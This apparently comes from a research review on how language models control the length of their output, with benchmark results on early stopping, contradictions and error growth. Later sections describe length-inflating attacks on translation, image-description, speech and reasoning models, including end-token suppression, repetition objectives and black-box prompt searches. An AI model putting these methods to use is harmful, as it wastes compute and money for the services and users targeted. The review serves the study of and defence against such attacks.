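GPT-5 lost nothing by writing less, so some of its usual length was unnecessary. The other eight models did worse, and the models that shortened their answers most had the largest losses. The share of full answers fell by 11 to 16 percentage points in models whose answers shrank by 64% to 68%, and by 34 to 45 points in models whose answers shrank by 86% to 93%. Nearly all of the lost full answers became partial answers, which suggests that the models dropped useful detail and kept the main point.

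These results support the view that models control length poorly. A one-sentence instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its answers from about 400 or 500 words to 30 or 40, which was too short for almost half the questions. The model did not match the length of its answers to what each question needed.

The scores may exaggerate the loss. The published instructions to the judge have a place for the model's answer but none for the user's question. If the judge saw only the answer, it may have marked short answers down because they looked incomplete. The researchers compared 100 of the judgements with those of human reviewers and found high agreement.

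A reminder also can't guarantee a limit, because the model may exceed the length it asks for and a malicious user may be able to remove or change it. Gu and colleagues distinguish such instructions, which encourage shorter output, from limits that the software enforces. A hard cap always holds, because the software counts tokens and stops the model at the limit. But a 5,000-token cap that stops the 1,200 trivia questions also cuts off a legitimate 10,000-word report.

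### Stopping too early

If the weakness is in controlling length, models should write answers that are too short as well as too long. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (ICML 2026), He, Yang and colleagues tested the opposite failure with a benchmark called VOLTBench. They asked models for documents with 5 to 500 sections and a set number of words per section. The tasks included stories, diaries, customer-service dialogues, Python functions and company profiles. They gave each model the same request five times to measure how much the length varied.

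The main measures are:

- Length accuracy: how close the mean length μ comes to the target T. The formula is 100 × (1 − |μ − T|/T), with a minimum of 0.
- Length variation: the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their mean.
- Story quality: an AI judge's score for six qualities, such as coherence and clarity, with an instruction to ignore length.
- Code accuracy: the share of sections that pass an automatic check.

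A model needs to do well on both length measures. If its five answers had 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 words, the mean would be 20,000 and the length accuracy would be 100, but the variation would be 35%. Low variation isn't enough either, because a model that stops after 200 words every time has zero variation.

The table shows results for a story with 100 sections. The published accuracy scores imply a target of 20,000 words, or 200 per section. The last row shows Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo, the decoding method that He and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

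| Model | Mean words | Length accuracy | Variation between runs | Story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 4.8% | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 6.0% | 8.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 9.3% | 2.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 350 | 1.7% | 26.5% | 82.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 6.5% | 55.5% | 76.0% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 31.6% | 45.4% | 66.7% |
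| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 | 78.3% | 14.0% | 86.7% |

Apart from LongWriter-8B, which was trained for long answers, every unmodified model wrote less than a tenth of the requested length. Some stopped early, often with a polite remark such as a hope that the sections had been helpful. Others skipped ahead. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B wrote ten chapters, jumped to chapter 40 and wrote that the story was finished. Models failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections and every request for more than 50.

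The text that the models did write was mostly good, which fits the view that the weakness is in stopping. Some models showed a similar pattern on code. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.8% for accuracy, although He and colleagues report that no model completed a request of this size. The score therefore seems to cover only the functions that the model wrote, nearly all of which were correct.

The results are less encouraging for models that wrote more or whose lengths varied most. LongWriter-8B wrote the longest stories of any unmodified model and had the lowest quality score. When He and colleagues read the answers of the most variable models, they found mostly early endings and repetitive loops. In one example, a story was normal for 18 chapters, lost its grammar in the next two, and then became strings of near-synonyms for "admired". The model failed at writing here, and a better-timed end token would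 only have hidden the failure.

Most of the tested models date from 2024, and newer ones undershoot much less. In the POLARIS tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the requested length even for the longest stories, although those requests were shorter than the 20,000 words in this test. The quality of their stories still fell despite the better length control.

### A remedy that keeps the model writing

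He and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention to the instructions. In successful stretches, attention to the prompt rose sharply at the start of each new section, a pattern consistent with using the prompt to determine what to write next. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, these peaks vanished after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. The researchers regard the link as a correlation, and Marwah and colleagues had found that attention to the prompt, used as the only signal, was worse than guessing at identifying repetitive answers.

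GLoBo changes the logits while the model writes, without any new training. It follows three rules:

1. Until the last section begins, it sets the end token's logit to minus infinity, so the model can't stop. It does the same for phrases that usually close a conversation.
2. Once a section has reached its target length, it waits for a full stop or a line break and then adds a large bonus to the tokens that begin the next section's title.
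3. If no such pause comes within about 100 tokens, it adds the bonus anyway.

With these rules, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 35 times as many words as before, while its story quality score stayed at 86.7%. It scored 100% for code accuracy, and generation slowed only from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second. The study's headline figures, a 148% increase in length and a 69% reduction in variation, match a comparison with LongWriter-8B, and the gain over Qwen2.5-7B is far larger.

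This is the best evidence for the view. The small model could write a much longer story of about the same judged quality, so it had stopped early for some reason other than lack of ability. The method also worked on requests without fixed sections, where it encouraged natural pauses instead of inserting titles. On the LongWriter study's own test, the method scored 86.8 out of 100 for quality on requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words.

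However, besides preventing the model from stopping, GLoBo starts a new section every 200 words or so in the 100-section task. This gives the model something new to write about and may keep it from falling into a loop. GLoBo reduced the share of three-word sequences that were repeats in the base model's output from 69% to 4%, although the share without GLoBo varied widely between outputs. If the model's only fault had been a badly timed end token, there would have been little repetition to remove.

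Roush and colleagues ran a purer test by switching off the end token, and the quality of their models' fiction fell by about half. Those models had no section titles to prompt the next part, and the judge and the models differed from those in the GLoBo study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a model that can't stop needs a plan for what to write next, and that when a model stops depends partly on whether it has anything left to write.

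## Whether quality falls as answers grow when nobody is attacking

The three views imply different results when a user asks for a long text. If long generation is unstable by nature, mistakes should become more frequent as the answer grows. If the cause is training, some models should maintain their quality while others decline. If the problem is that models don't stop when they should, the text should stay good for as long as the model has something left to write. Most tests count the mistakes in a whole answer or give each answer one score, and both measures can get worse with length under any of the three views.

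### More mistakes without worse writing

Suppose a model makes mistakes at random, at a constant average rate of one per 1,000 words. A 1,000-word text then has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and a 10,000-word text has a chance of about 1 in 22,000, even though the error rate is the same.

The table compares this model with a second one whose error rate rises. The second model also makes one mistake on average in its first 1,000 words, but in each further 1,000 words it makes 0.2 more than in the 1,000 before.

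| Length in words | Steady rate: mistakes | Steady rate: chance of none | Rising rate: mistakes | Rising rate: mistakes per 1,000 words | Rising rate: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 14% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 7 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 19 | 1.9 | almost 0 |

A test that counts only flawless answers could hardly distinguish the two models. Even at 5,000 words, where the second model makes 40% more mistakes, the success rates are 0.7% and 0.1%, too close to separate with a few hundred answers.

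The error rate can also rise because mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of items wrong until its first mistake and 20% wrong after it. Averaged over many answers, the error rate climbs from 1% at the first item to 8% at the 50th and 17% at the 200th. Length itself has no effect here, because an answer with no mistakes in its first 199 items still has only a 1% chance of getting the 200th wrong. To separate this from an effect of length, researchers have to compare answers with the same history of mistakes, or add or remove earlier mistakes themselves.

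### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* counts errors in ordinary prose. For the paper, researchers at Microsoft and the Singapore University of Technology and Design turned existing stories into 2,000 prompts, each asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts gave only a premise, while others gave an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

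The researchers counted contradictions, such as a character's eyes being blue in one paragraph and emerald eleven paragraphs later. They sorted these into 19 types under five headings: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. To find the contradictions, OpenAI's o4-mini picked out passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs, and then recorded both quotations with the reason they clashed.

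To test the checker, the researchers planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. It found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories each found fewer than a fifth of the contradictions on average.

More than 30 systems wrote stories for the test. The table shows a selection, with the number of contradictions that the checker found.

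| System | Mean story length in words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

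GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had four times as many contradictions per story as GPT-4o, but fewer relative to length. It averaged 0.37 detected contradictions per story, so about 69% of its stories would have none detected if contradictions fell at random. Adjusting for the checker's misses and false alarms raises the average to about 0.6 and lowers the expected share of stories without contradictions to about 55%.

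Comparing different models reveals little about the effect of length, because stronger models also tend to write more. When the researchers compared longer and shorter stories from the same model, they found that the number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with length. The correlation between length and error count was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When errors plotted against answer length form a straight line, the error rate is constant only if the line passes through zero. If a model averages 0.1 contradictions at 2,000 words, 0.5 at 6,000 and 0.9 at 10,000, the points lie on a straight line, but the rate per 10,000 words rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and then 0.9. The published correlations measure how closely the points follow a line, not where the line starts, so they are consistent with either a steady rate or a modest rise.

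The chances for contradiction also grow faster with a story's length than the chances for most other mistakes, because each contradiction involves two passages. A story with 100 stated facts has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and a story with 200 has 19,900. If a model were equally likely to contradict any earlier fact, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the number of contradictions. At a flat rate per word, the number only doubles, so a flat rate is a better result for the models than it first appears.

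The positions of the contradictions support the same conclusion. For the seven types the researchers mapped, the contradicting passage came on average between 12% and 49% of the way through the story. If contradictions occurred at a steady rate, the average would be 50%, and if the rate rose, it would be later. One exception was GPT-5's contradictions about dates and seasons, which came 91% of the way through on average, but GPT-5 made very few errors of any kind.

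Contradictions also differ from repetition loops, which lower a model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token). In two Qwen models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the whole text. A detector that flags low entropy, as part of the Fatigue Index does, could therefore miss a contradiction.

### Errors that a model judge overlooks

All of these counts depend on how well o4-mini finds errors in long texts, and some model judges seem to get worse at this as the text grows. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score answers and often guide the training of other models. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two versions of each answer, one with a false statement or harmful content and the other with a similar but correct or harmless passage in the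 same place. The judge had to prefer the sound version.

The researchers planted one error per 1,000 tokens, so the longest answers contained eight. GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally did worse as they got longer, even though longer answers gave it more chances to notice something wrong. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end.

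The other judge was an 8-billion-parameter classifier, which outputs a score without writing any text. Its accuracy held up much better as answers got longer, though it was better at finding errors near the end. So not every judge has this weakness, and a test of two judges can't show how widespread it is.

A judge that misses a larger share of the errors in longer texts makes a rising error rate look flatter than it is. Suppose the true rate doubles between 1,000-word and 8,000-word texts, from one mistake per 1,000 words to two, while the share the judge finds drops from 80% to 40%. The measured rate is then 0.8 mistakes per 1,000 words at both lengths. *Lost in Stories* reports how many planted errors its checker found for each kind of contradiction, but not for each length, so its contradiction counts could hide a rise in the same way. Its checker may be less affected by length than GPT-4o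 was, because it compares specific passages before reaching a verdict.

Judges also identified the best answer less often when they scored each answer separately than when they chose from a group. On the main benchmark, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61% to 41%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 74% to 59%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ties, because the models often gave good and bad answers the same score, which counted as a failure. Most tests of long writing, including POLARIS, score answers separately, so small differences in quality between long answers can easily go undetected.

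### Long tasks that a program can check

One way around the problem is to set tasks whose requirements are easy to verify. In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) asked models to write diaries, menus, skyscraper designs and city plans in many short sections. The shorter version required about 16,000 tokens, for example a diary entry for every week of a year, and the longer one required about 32,000, with an entry for every day.

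Each request included instructions tied to particular sections. One might place a gym on the 34th floor of the skyscraper, reserve floors 1 to 9 for a shopping centre, and put a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th up. The researchers measured three things:

- Completion: the share of the required sections that the model wrote.
- Compliance where written: the share of instructions that the model followed, counting only those whose sections it wrote.
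- Overall compliance: the share of all the instructions that it followed.

The table shows results for five of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Completion, 16K → 32K | Compliance where written, 16K → 32K | Overall compliance, 16K → 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% → 77.6% | 23.4% → 28.9% | 22.0% → 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 43.3% | 29.2% → 26.3% |
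| Qwen2 72B | 94.3% → 66.2% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 27.1% → 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% → 48.2% | 25.7% → 35.4% | 20.4% → 15.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% → 60.5% | 34.4% → 36.3% | 27.2% → 20.3% |

Overall compliance fell at the longer length in ten of the eleven models tested at both lengths, because the models left more sections out. Some wrote only the sections that the instructions mentioned, and others stopped after the first part. In the sections that the models did write, compliance rose in all eleven. This fits the view that the weakness is in stopping, as the missing sections in VOLTBench did.

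The rise in compliance doesn't mean that models write better at greater length, because they may have skipped the sections they would have handled worst. The mix of instructions also differed between the versions. Every request had five instructions for single sections, one for a range and one that recurred, and the recurring instruction comes up more often in a longer document. Compliance was also low at both lengths. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a steep rise in the error rate, and it doesn't depend on a judge's impression of quality.

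Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, found that quality clearly declined as answers grew longer. They gave 23 models seven tasks, each in versions that called for about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with 200 examples of each version. The tasks were repairing the style of Python code, writing a biography from a list of facts, analysing sales records, writing a news article to a style guide, producing a long list with one entry in a set position, simulating a simple machine step by step, and putting shuffled paragraphs in order.

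Every model scored lower at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000. DeepSeek-R1, which had the best average, fell from 63.9 out of 100 at 1,000 tokens to 59.3 at 2,000, 52.9 at 4,000 and 42.3 at 8,000. Its decline per token slowed, from 4.6 points for the first extra 1,000 tokens to about 2.6 points per 1,000 between 4,000 and 8,000. GPT-4o lost more than half of its score, from 56.2 to 25.0, while the larger of two Llama 4 models lost about a quarter, from 55.8 to 42.1.

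The tasks changed as the answers got longer. A longer biography had more facts to include, and a longer sales report had more records to read and more questions to answer. Inputs were up to 64,000 tokens long. Xiao and colleagues also took points off for the wrong length and combined the parts of each score with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest part. An answer that scores 90% for content and 30% for length gets 45%, where an ordinary average would give 60%. A model that got worse only at producing the right length would therefore appear to write much worse.

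The kinds of failure support this reading. The researchers examined 1,400 answers from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used GPT-5 to sort the faults, then checked them by hand. The most common fault, at 30%, was following the easy instructions and ignoring the harder ones. In 17% of cases, the model never finished its reasoning and had too little of its token budget left for the answer. In 14%, it followed instructions less well as the output went on. Only 17 of the 1,233 faults, or 1.4%, were redundant or looping text.

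Tasks in which each step depends on the one before were especially hard. In the machine simulation, one wrong state leads to further wrong states, and no model scored above 33.1 out of 100. Most models scored above 60 on biographies, where a missing fact does not affect the others. The two tasks differ in many ways, but we would expect this gap if mistakes spread only when later parts depend on earlier ones.

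*LongWeave* only partly avoids the judging problem, because four of its tasks rely on a model for part of the score. For the same code repairs by Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 51.6 with DeepSeek-V3 as judge and 0.8 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Total scores from the larger judges were much closer together, ranging from 30.1 to 31.8.

### Whether one mistake leads to the next

If mistakes spread, an answer that starts badly should continue badly. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this with factual questions in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, had OpenAI's o3-mini write five questions on each, and corrected the questions by hand. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered every question twice, once alone and once in a request with the other four on the same topic.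 Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones.

All but the two smallest models did better when they answered the questions one at a time. When the questions were combined, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth, or about 5 percentage points per position. The researchers concluded that handling several requests at once makes it harder for a model to retrieve each fact.

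Part of the fall probably came from the later questions being harder to begin with, perhaps because o3-mini tended to start with the best-known fact about a topic. If position alone were responsible, the later questions would be as easy as the first when asked separately, and the models should have got about 51% of all the separate questions right. Most got only 30% to 50%.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. A model got the next answer right 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and suggest that errors cascade.

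Runs like these can appear even if no answer affects another. The researchers took half of their topics from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and each answer is independent. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers in a row, the topic is probably obscure, and the next answer is right about 24% of the time. These figures almost match the published ones, so the runs are weak evidence that one mistake causes another.

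The DNA experiment by Amit and colleagues is much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the earlier text themselves. It was part of a study of 55 models with half a billion to 358 billion parameters, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did six tasks, each with one correct answer: two kinds of matrix arithmetic, predicting the output of computer code, logical deduction, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, and listing every word of a given kind in a passage. Across the tasks, models were more accurate early in their answers than later.

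The researchers chose 4,910 points in the models' DNA answers and made about 46,000 edited versions of the text before those points. The table shows the average change in the chance that the next letter was right, in percentage points. The adjusted rows separate the effect of the whole answer from that of its last ten letters.

| Text edited | Wrong letters put in | Wrong letters corrected |
|---|---|---|
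| Whole answer so far | −23 | +12 |
| Whole answer, adjusted for the last ten letters | −21 | +8 |
| Last ten letters | −24 | +6 |
| Last ten letters, adjusted for the whole answer | −16 | +3 |

Amit and colleagues found that mistakes did two to six times as much harm as corrections did good, but they did not test why. A likely explanation is that a single wrong letter is enough to spoil a clean answer, while an answer full of mistakes stays flawed until nearly all of them are fixed. If half of the earlier letters are wrong and the researchers fix half of those, a quarter are still wrong.

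The model's own mistakes may also be symptoms of another problem. If the model has lost its place in the input sequence, correcting the letters it has written won't necessarily help it find its place again. By contrast, a planted mistake damages an answer that was going well. The averages also cover edits of different sizes, so the exact ratios are less informative than the direction of the effect.

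The experiment also shows that uncontrolled comparisons can exaggerate how much early mistakes cause later ones. In the models' unedited answers, when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, accuracy afterwards was only about 50%. In the DNA experiment, changing 15% of the earlier letters moved the chance of a correct next letter by only about 6 percentage points on average. Even if planted mistakes did three times as much damage as that average, the effect would be under 20 points. Much of the link between early and late mistakes must therefore have another cause, most likely that some problems were too hard for the model from the start.

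Reasoning models were far more accurate than ordinary models of the same design and size, but no better at withstanding earlier mistakes. The link between early and late mistakes appeared in most tasks, but was weaker for code and stronger for one of the two kinds of matrix arithmetic.

### The effect of length in the DNA task

Accuracy fell with length, but the decline levelled off early. Among answers with the same share of earlier mistakes, the chance that the next letter was right fell by 43 percentage points between the start and the longest answers, nearly twice the average effect of planting mistakes.

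The estimated chance of an answer with no mistakes fell from 92% to 23%. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed would be right 25% of the time. The curve may have levelled off only because accuracy had already fallen to about the level of guessing, in which case the levelling would be weak evidence that length stops mattering.

These figures are statistical estimates, and the one for a flawless answer at the greatest length may be well off because few real answers stay flawless for long. Correct answers averaged only about 97 letters in the DNA task and about three numbers in one of the matrix tasks. The study covers the first hundred or so items of an exact copying task, where it is easy to lose one's place in a long string of similar letters. Names, events and headings make this less likely in a story or report.

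### Which kinds of task show a rising rate

Error rates rise most clearly on tasks that require an exact transformation of a long, uniform input, such as the DNA task and the tests by Hou and colleagues. Stories show no clear rise up to about 10,000 words, and the *LongGenBench* models followed instructions at least as well in what they wrote for the longer task as in what they wrote for the shorter one. Both results are evidence against the view that long generation is inherently unstable, although a judge may have missed errors in the stories and the models may have skipped the hardest sections of the longer task.

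Contradictions in stories appear to occur at a steady rate, but no study has confirmed this with a judge whose accuracy is known at each length. The only cause that researchers have confirmed by changing the text is that earlier mistakes lead to later ones, and only in one artificial task. Mistakes may spread less in prose than in a string of letters, because a wrong date can affect a later calculation without making the rest of the text worse.

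The differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. Under the same conditions, one model lost a quarter of its *LongWeave* score and another lost more than half. In stories of nearly the same length, GPT-5 contradicted itself about a fifth as often per word as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

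## Whether pressure toward length works outside conversation

The 2023 scores are hard to interpret because a chat reply has no correct length or wording. Translations and transcripts are easier to judge. A translation should end when the source sentence ends, and a transcript should end when the speaker stops, so any further text is excess. A transcript also has a correct wording, so researchers can count its mistakes.

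These tasks make it easier to test whether the weakness is in stopping. If it is, an attacked model should still write what the task requires and then add unwanted text. If training causes the weakness, models with similar training should share it, even if their designs differ.

### Translation

Researchers attacked translation models before they attacked chatbots. For *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined 1,455 translation systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of the 1,400 systems with a stated output cap, 98% set it between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than most sentences need. A cap of 42 tokens would cut off about half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations in a collection of United Nations documents. With caps set so high in practice, ordinary translations stay short only because the model produces an end token.

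NMTSloth is a white-box attack that changes one to three places in a sentence. It can insert a character, as a typing mistake would, replace a token with any other, or replace a word with one that keeps the sentence's grammatical structure. The objective is the average over all output positions of

p(end token) + p(token the model currently writes)

Lowering the first term delays the end of the translation. Lowering the second pushes the model toward different words, which also affects when it stops. The program finds the input words that most affect this sum, tries many replacements, and keeps the one that gives the longest translation.

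The table shows how much longer the translations became after a single change. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for each of three public models.

| Model | Output cap | One character inserted | One token replaced | One word replaced, same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | +564% | +2,698% | +142% |
| AllenAI WMT14 | 200 | +35% | +25% | +66% |
| T5 | 200 | +169% | +307% | +78% |

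The caps probably limited some of these increases. Replacing two tokens lengthened T5's translations by 329%, and replacing a third made them no longer. This would happen if every attacked translation reached the 200-token cap and normal ones averaged 47 tokens.

Chen and colleagues did not measure the quality of the translations. A translation 28 times its normal length can't be faithful as a whole, because most of it corresponds to nothing in the source. Its opening may still be correct, but the published results don't show whether it is. They do show that attacks designed to cause wrong translations have little effect on length. Of four older attacks of this kind, none lengthened the output by as much as 20%, and some shortened it.

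The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise the attacked sentences from the model's internal representation of the input, which is computed before the model writes anything. Its accuracy was 87% in the worst case and at least 98% in all the others. The representation was therefore already abnormal before translation began, which suggests that the overlong translations did not depend on small errors building up. However, the classifier was trained on sentences produced by the same attack, so it may have recognised the attack's typical edits.

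*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to nine models, including one that completes sentences and one that writes computer code, and added a black-box version that finds the most influential words without access to the model's internals. Adding a single letter to a request raised the code model's response time from 0.58 to 9.13 seconds. Across the nine models, changing one character or token raised the average response time by between 325% and 3,244%. The paper reports time and energy but not the quality of the generated code, which would have been a good test because a program can check whether code works.

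### Image description

Many models can also describe pictures, so an attacker can target them through images. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) left the user's question unchanged and altered each colour value in the image by at most 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They used the model's internals to work out the changes.

One of LingoLoop's two objectives lowers the probability of the end token, with more weight on the places where the model would normally stop. To find those places, the researchers had each model describe 10,000 images and recorded how probable the end token was after each part of speech. It was much more probable after punctuation than after adjectives. Equal pressure at every position would therefore waste effort in the middle of phrases, where the model is unlikely to stop anyway.

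The other objective encourages repetition. As a model writes, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers found that these lists had smaller and less varied magnitudes when the output was repetitive. LingoLoop therefore alters the image to shrink these magnitudes, which narrows the range of text the model produces.

The researchers tested four open models on 200 photographs from a standard collection, with a cap of 1,024 tokens and greedy decoding.

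| Model | Normal description, mean tokens | Same amount of random noise | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 86 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 68 | 1,020 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 88 | 798 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 75 | 554 |

Random noise had almost no effect on output length, so an imperfect image alone did not make the models write more. When the researchers relaxed the cap on output length, outputs had up to 367 times as many tokens as normal.

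In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, descriptions averaged 68 tokens without an attack, 927 when the attack only lowered the end token's probability, and 562 when it used only the repetition objective. The repetition objective doesn't include the end token, so pushing a model toward repetitive text can be enough to keep it from stopping. This fits the finding that attacks based on loops come closer to the output cap than attacks that only delay the end token.

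But LingoLoop works even without exact repetition. The researchers turned on a rule that stops a model from using any pair of consecutive tokens more than once in an answer, so it can't repeat a phrase word for word. The attacked descriptions still averaged 1,024 tokens. The rule also lengthened normal descriptions to 207 tokens, probably because it forced the model into unusual wording.

Fu and colleagues measured tokens, energy and time in their main tests, but did not score the descriptions for accuracy. They measured repetition in a smaller experiment with batches of 20 images. The more attacked images a batch contained, the longer and more repetitive the output became. The text got worse in at least one respect, but the attack was designed to make it repetitive, so this is not evidence that length alone causes repetition.

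### Speech recognition

The closest parallel to the 2023 chatbot result is in speech recognition. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks Whisper, a family of OpenAI models that turn recordings into text one token at a time. Like DGSlow, which Zexin Li also worked on, it aims to make the output both wrong and long. The attacker adds noise to the recording that people would generally not hear, and needs access to the model's internals to compute it.

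DGSlow pushes a model toward mistakes and longer output at the same time. Gao and colleagues separated these aims because they expected one to overwhelm the other. The pressure toward mistakes is spread across many words in the transcript, while the pressure toward length depends mainly on one token at the end. Their program therefore spends its first 50 steps making the correct transcript less probable and then works on length.

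In this later stage, one objective lowers the end token's probability at the last position and raises that of the most likely alternative. A doubling objective takes the model's current transcript, removes the end token, and rewards the model for writing the text twice. The program repeats this step at regular intervals. If the model doubles its output each time, a 20-token transcript grows to 40 tokens, then 80, then 160.

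The researchers measured quality by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Before scoring, they cut each transcript to the length of the correct one, so the extra text could not raise the error rate. The 2023 chatbot study had no such control. The table shows the results for 500 audiobook recordings.

| Whisper model | Parameters | Mean tokens, normal → attacked | Word error rate, normal → attacked |
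|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 22 → 296 | 7% → 91% |
| Base | 74 million | 22 → 300 | 5% → 88% |
| Small | 244 million | 22 → 214 | 4% → 74% |
| Medium | 769 million | 22 → 234 | 3% → 64% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 22 → 301 | 3% → 54% |

Larger models made fewer mistakes under attack, but the largest wrote as much as the smallest. This fits the view that difficulty stopping is a separate weakness from making mistakes.

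Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see what each does, using the smallest model and a different set of 500 recordings.

| What the noise was designed to do | Mean tokens | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original recording) | 19 | 5% |
| Cause wrong words | 31 | 94% |
| Delay the end token | 116 | 47% |
| Double the transcript | 270 | 7% |
| Delay the end token and double the transcript | 293 | 28% |
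| All three | 297 | 91% |

The attacks could change transcript length and accuracy largely separately. The doubling objective made transcripts nearly 15 times as long but raised the error rate in the opening only from 5.3% to 7.0%. The attack on accuracy alone made almost every word wrong in transcripts of 31 tokens.

This is the best evidence from any of these attacks that extra length need not damage the text the task required. But the doubling objective rewards the model for keeping its current transcript, so it protects the opening by design. The whole output is also useless as a transcript, since a reader would have to find the one copy that matters among the repeats.

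With greedy decoding, a model writes the opening of its output before any of the extra text exists, so the extra text can't cause mistakes there. When noise meant only to delay the end token raises the error rate to 47%, the noise must also have disturbed the model's recognition of the speech. Likewise, if an edited message makes the first sentence of a chatbot's reply worse, the reply's later length is not the cause.

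Adding the length objectives made the largest Whisper model's openings worse, however. Its error rate was about 33% with noise designed only to cause mistakes and 54% with the full attack. One possible reason is that repetition can begin almost immediately. In a sample transcript of a sentence about printing, an attacked model wrote "and her voice" more than 100 times, starting within the first few words. The published results don't identify which model wrote it.

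An older attack that only delays the end token produced a sample closer to a pure failure to stop. The model transcribed a long sentence about medieval craftsmen with a 16% error rate, added a few stray words, and then wrote "Yeah, you're not" about 18 times. Deleting the ending would leave a usable transcript.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models should be useful for separating length from quality, because researchers can grade the final answer without grading the reasoning. If an attack makes a model use 20,000 tokens on a simple sum and the model still gets it right, the attack has wasted time and money but hasn't made the answer worse.

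Gu and colleagues cite a report of one innocent-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Many attackers aim to preserve the answer, but Gu and colleagues warn that attacks which cause repetition or truncated output may not do so. A measurement would be stronger evidence than the attackers' aim, and the closest one comes from the attack on programming models described earlier, after which nearly all of the code still worked.

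Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, attacked reasoning models through their ordinary interfaces, with no access to internals. Their program writes 20-token prompts, sends them to the model and uses the number of tokens in each reply to adjust the next round of prompts. It optimises only for length and stops when the replies are long enough or the budget runs out.

The attack can't show whether answers stay correct. A string of 20 tokens chosen only for the length of the reply may not contain a question, so there may be no right answer to compare the reply with. Li and colleagues did not grade the replies.

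They tested eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI model they call GPT-o4, and DeepSeek R1. On seven of the models, the search beat all the rival methods at every budget. The exception was Llama 3.2, a small model without a reasoning mode, on which the search did not beat them all at very low budgets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search needed 10,000 output tokens to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000. At the time, that cost about 10 cents for Gemini and 2 cents for DeepSeek. For the other models, the search needed up to 100,000 tokens.

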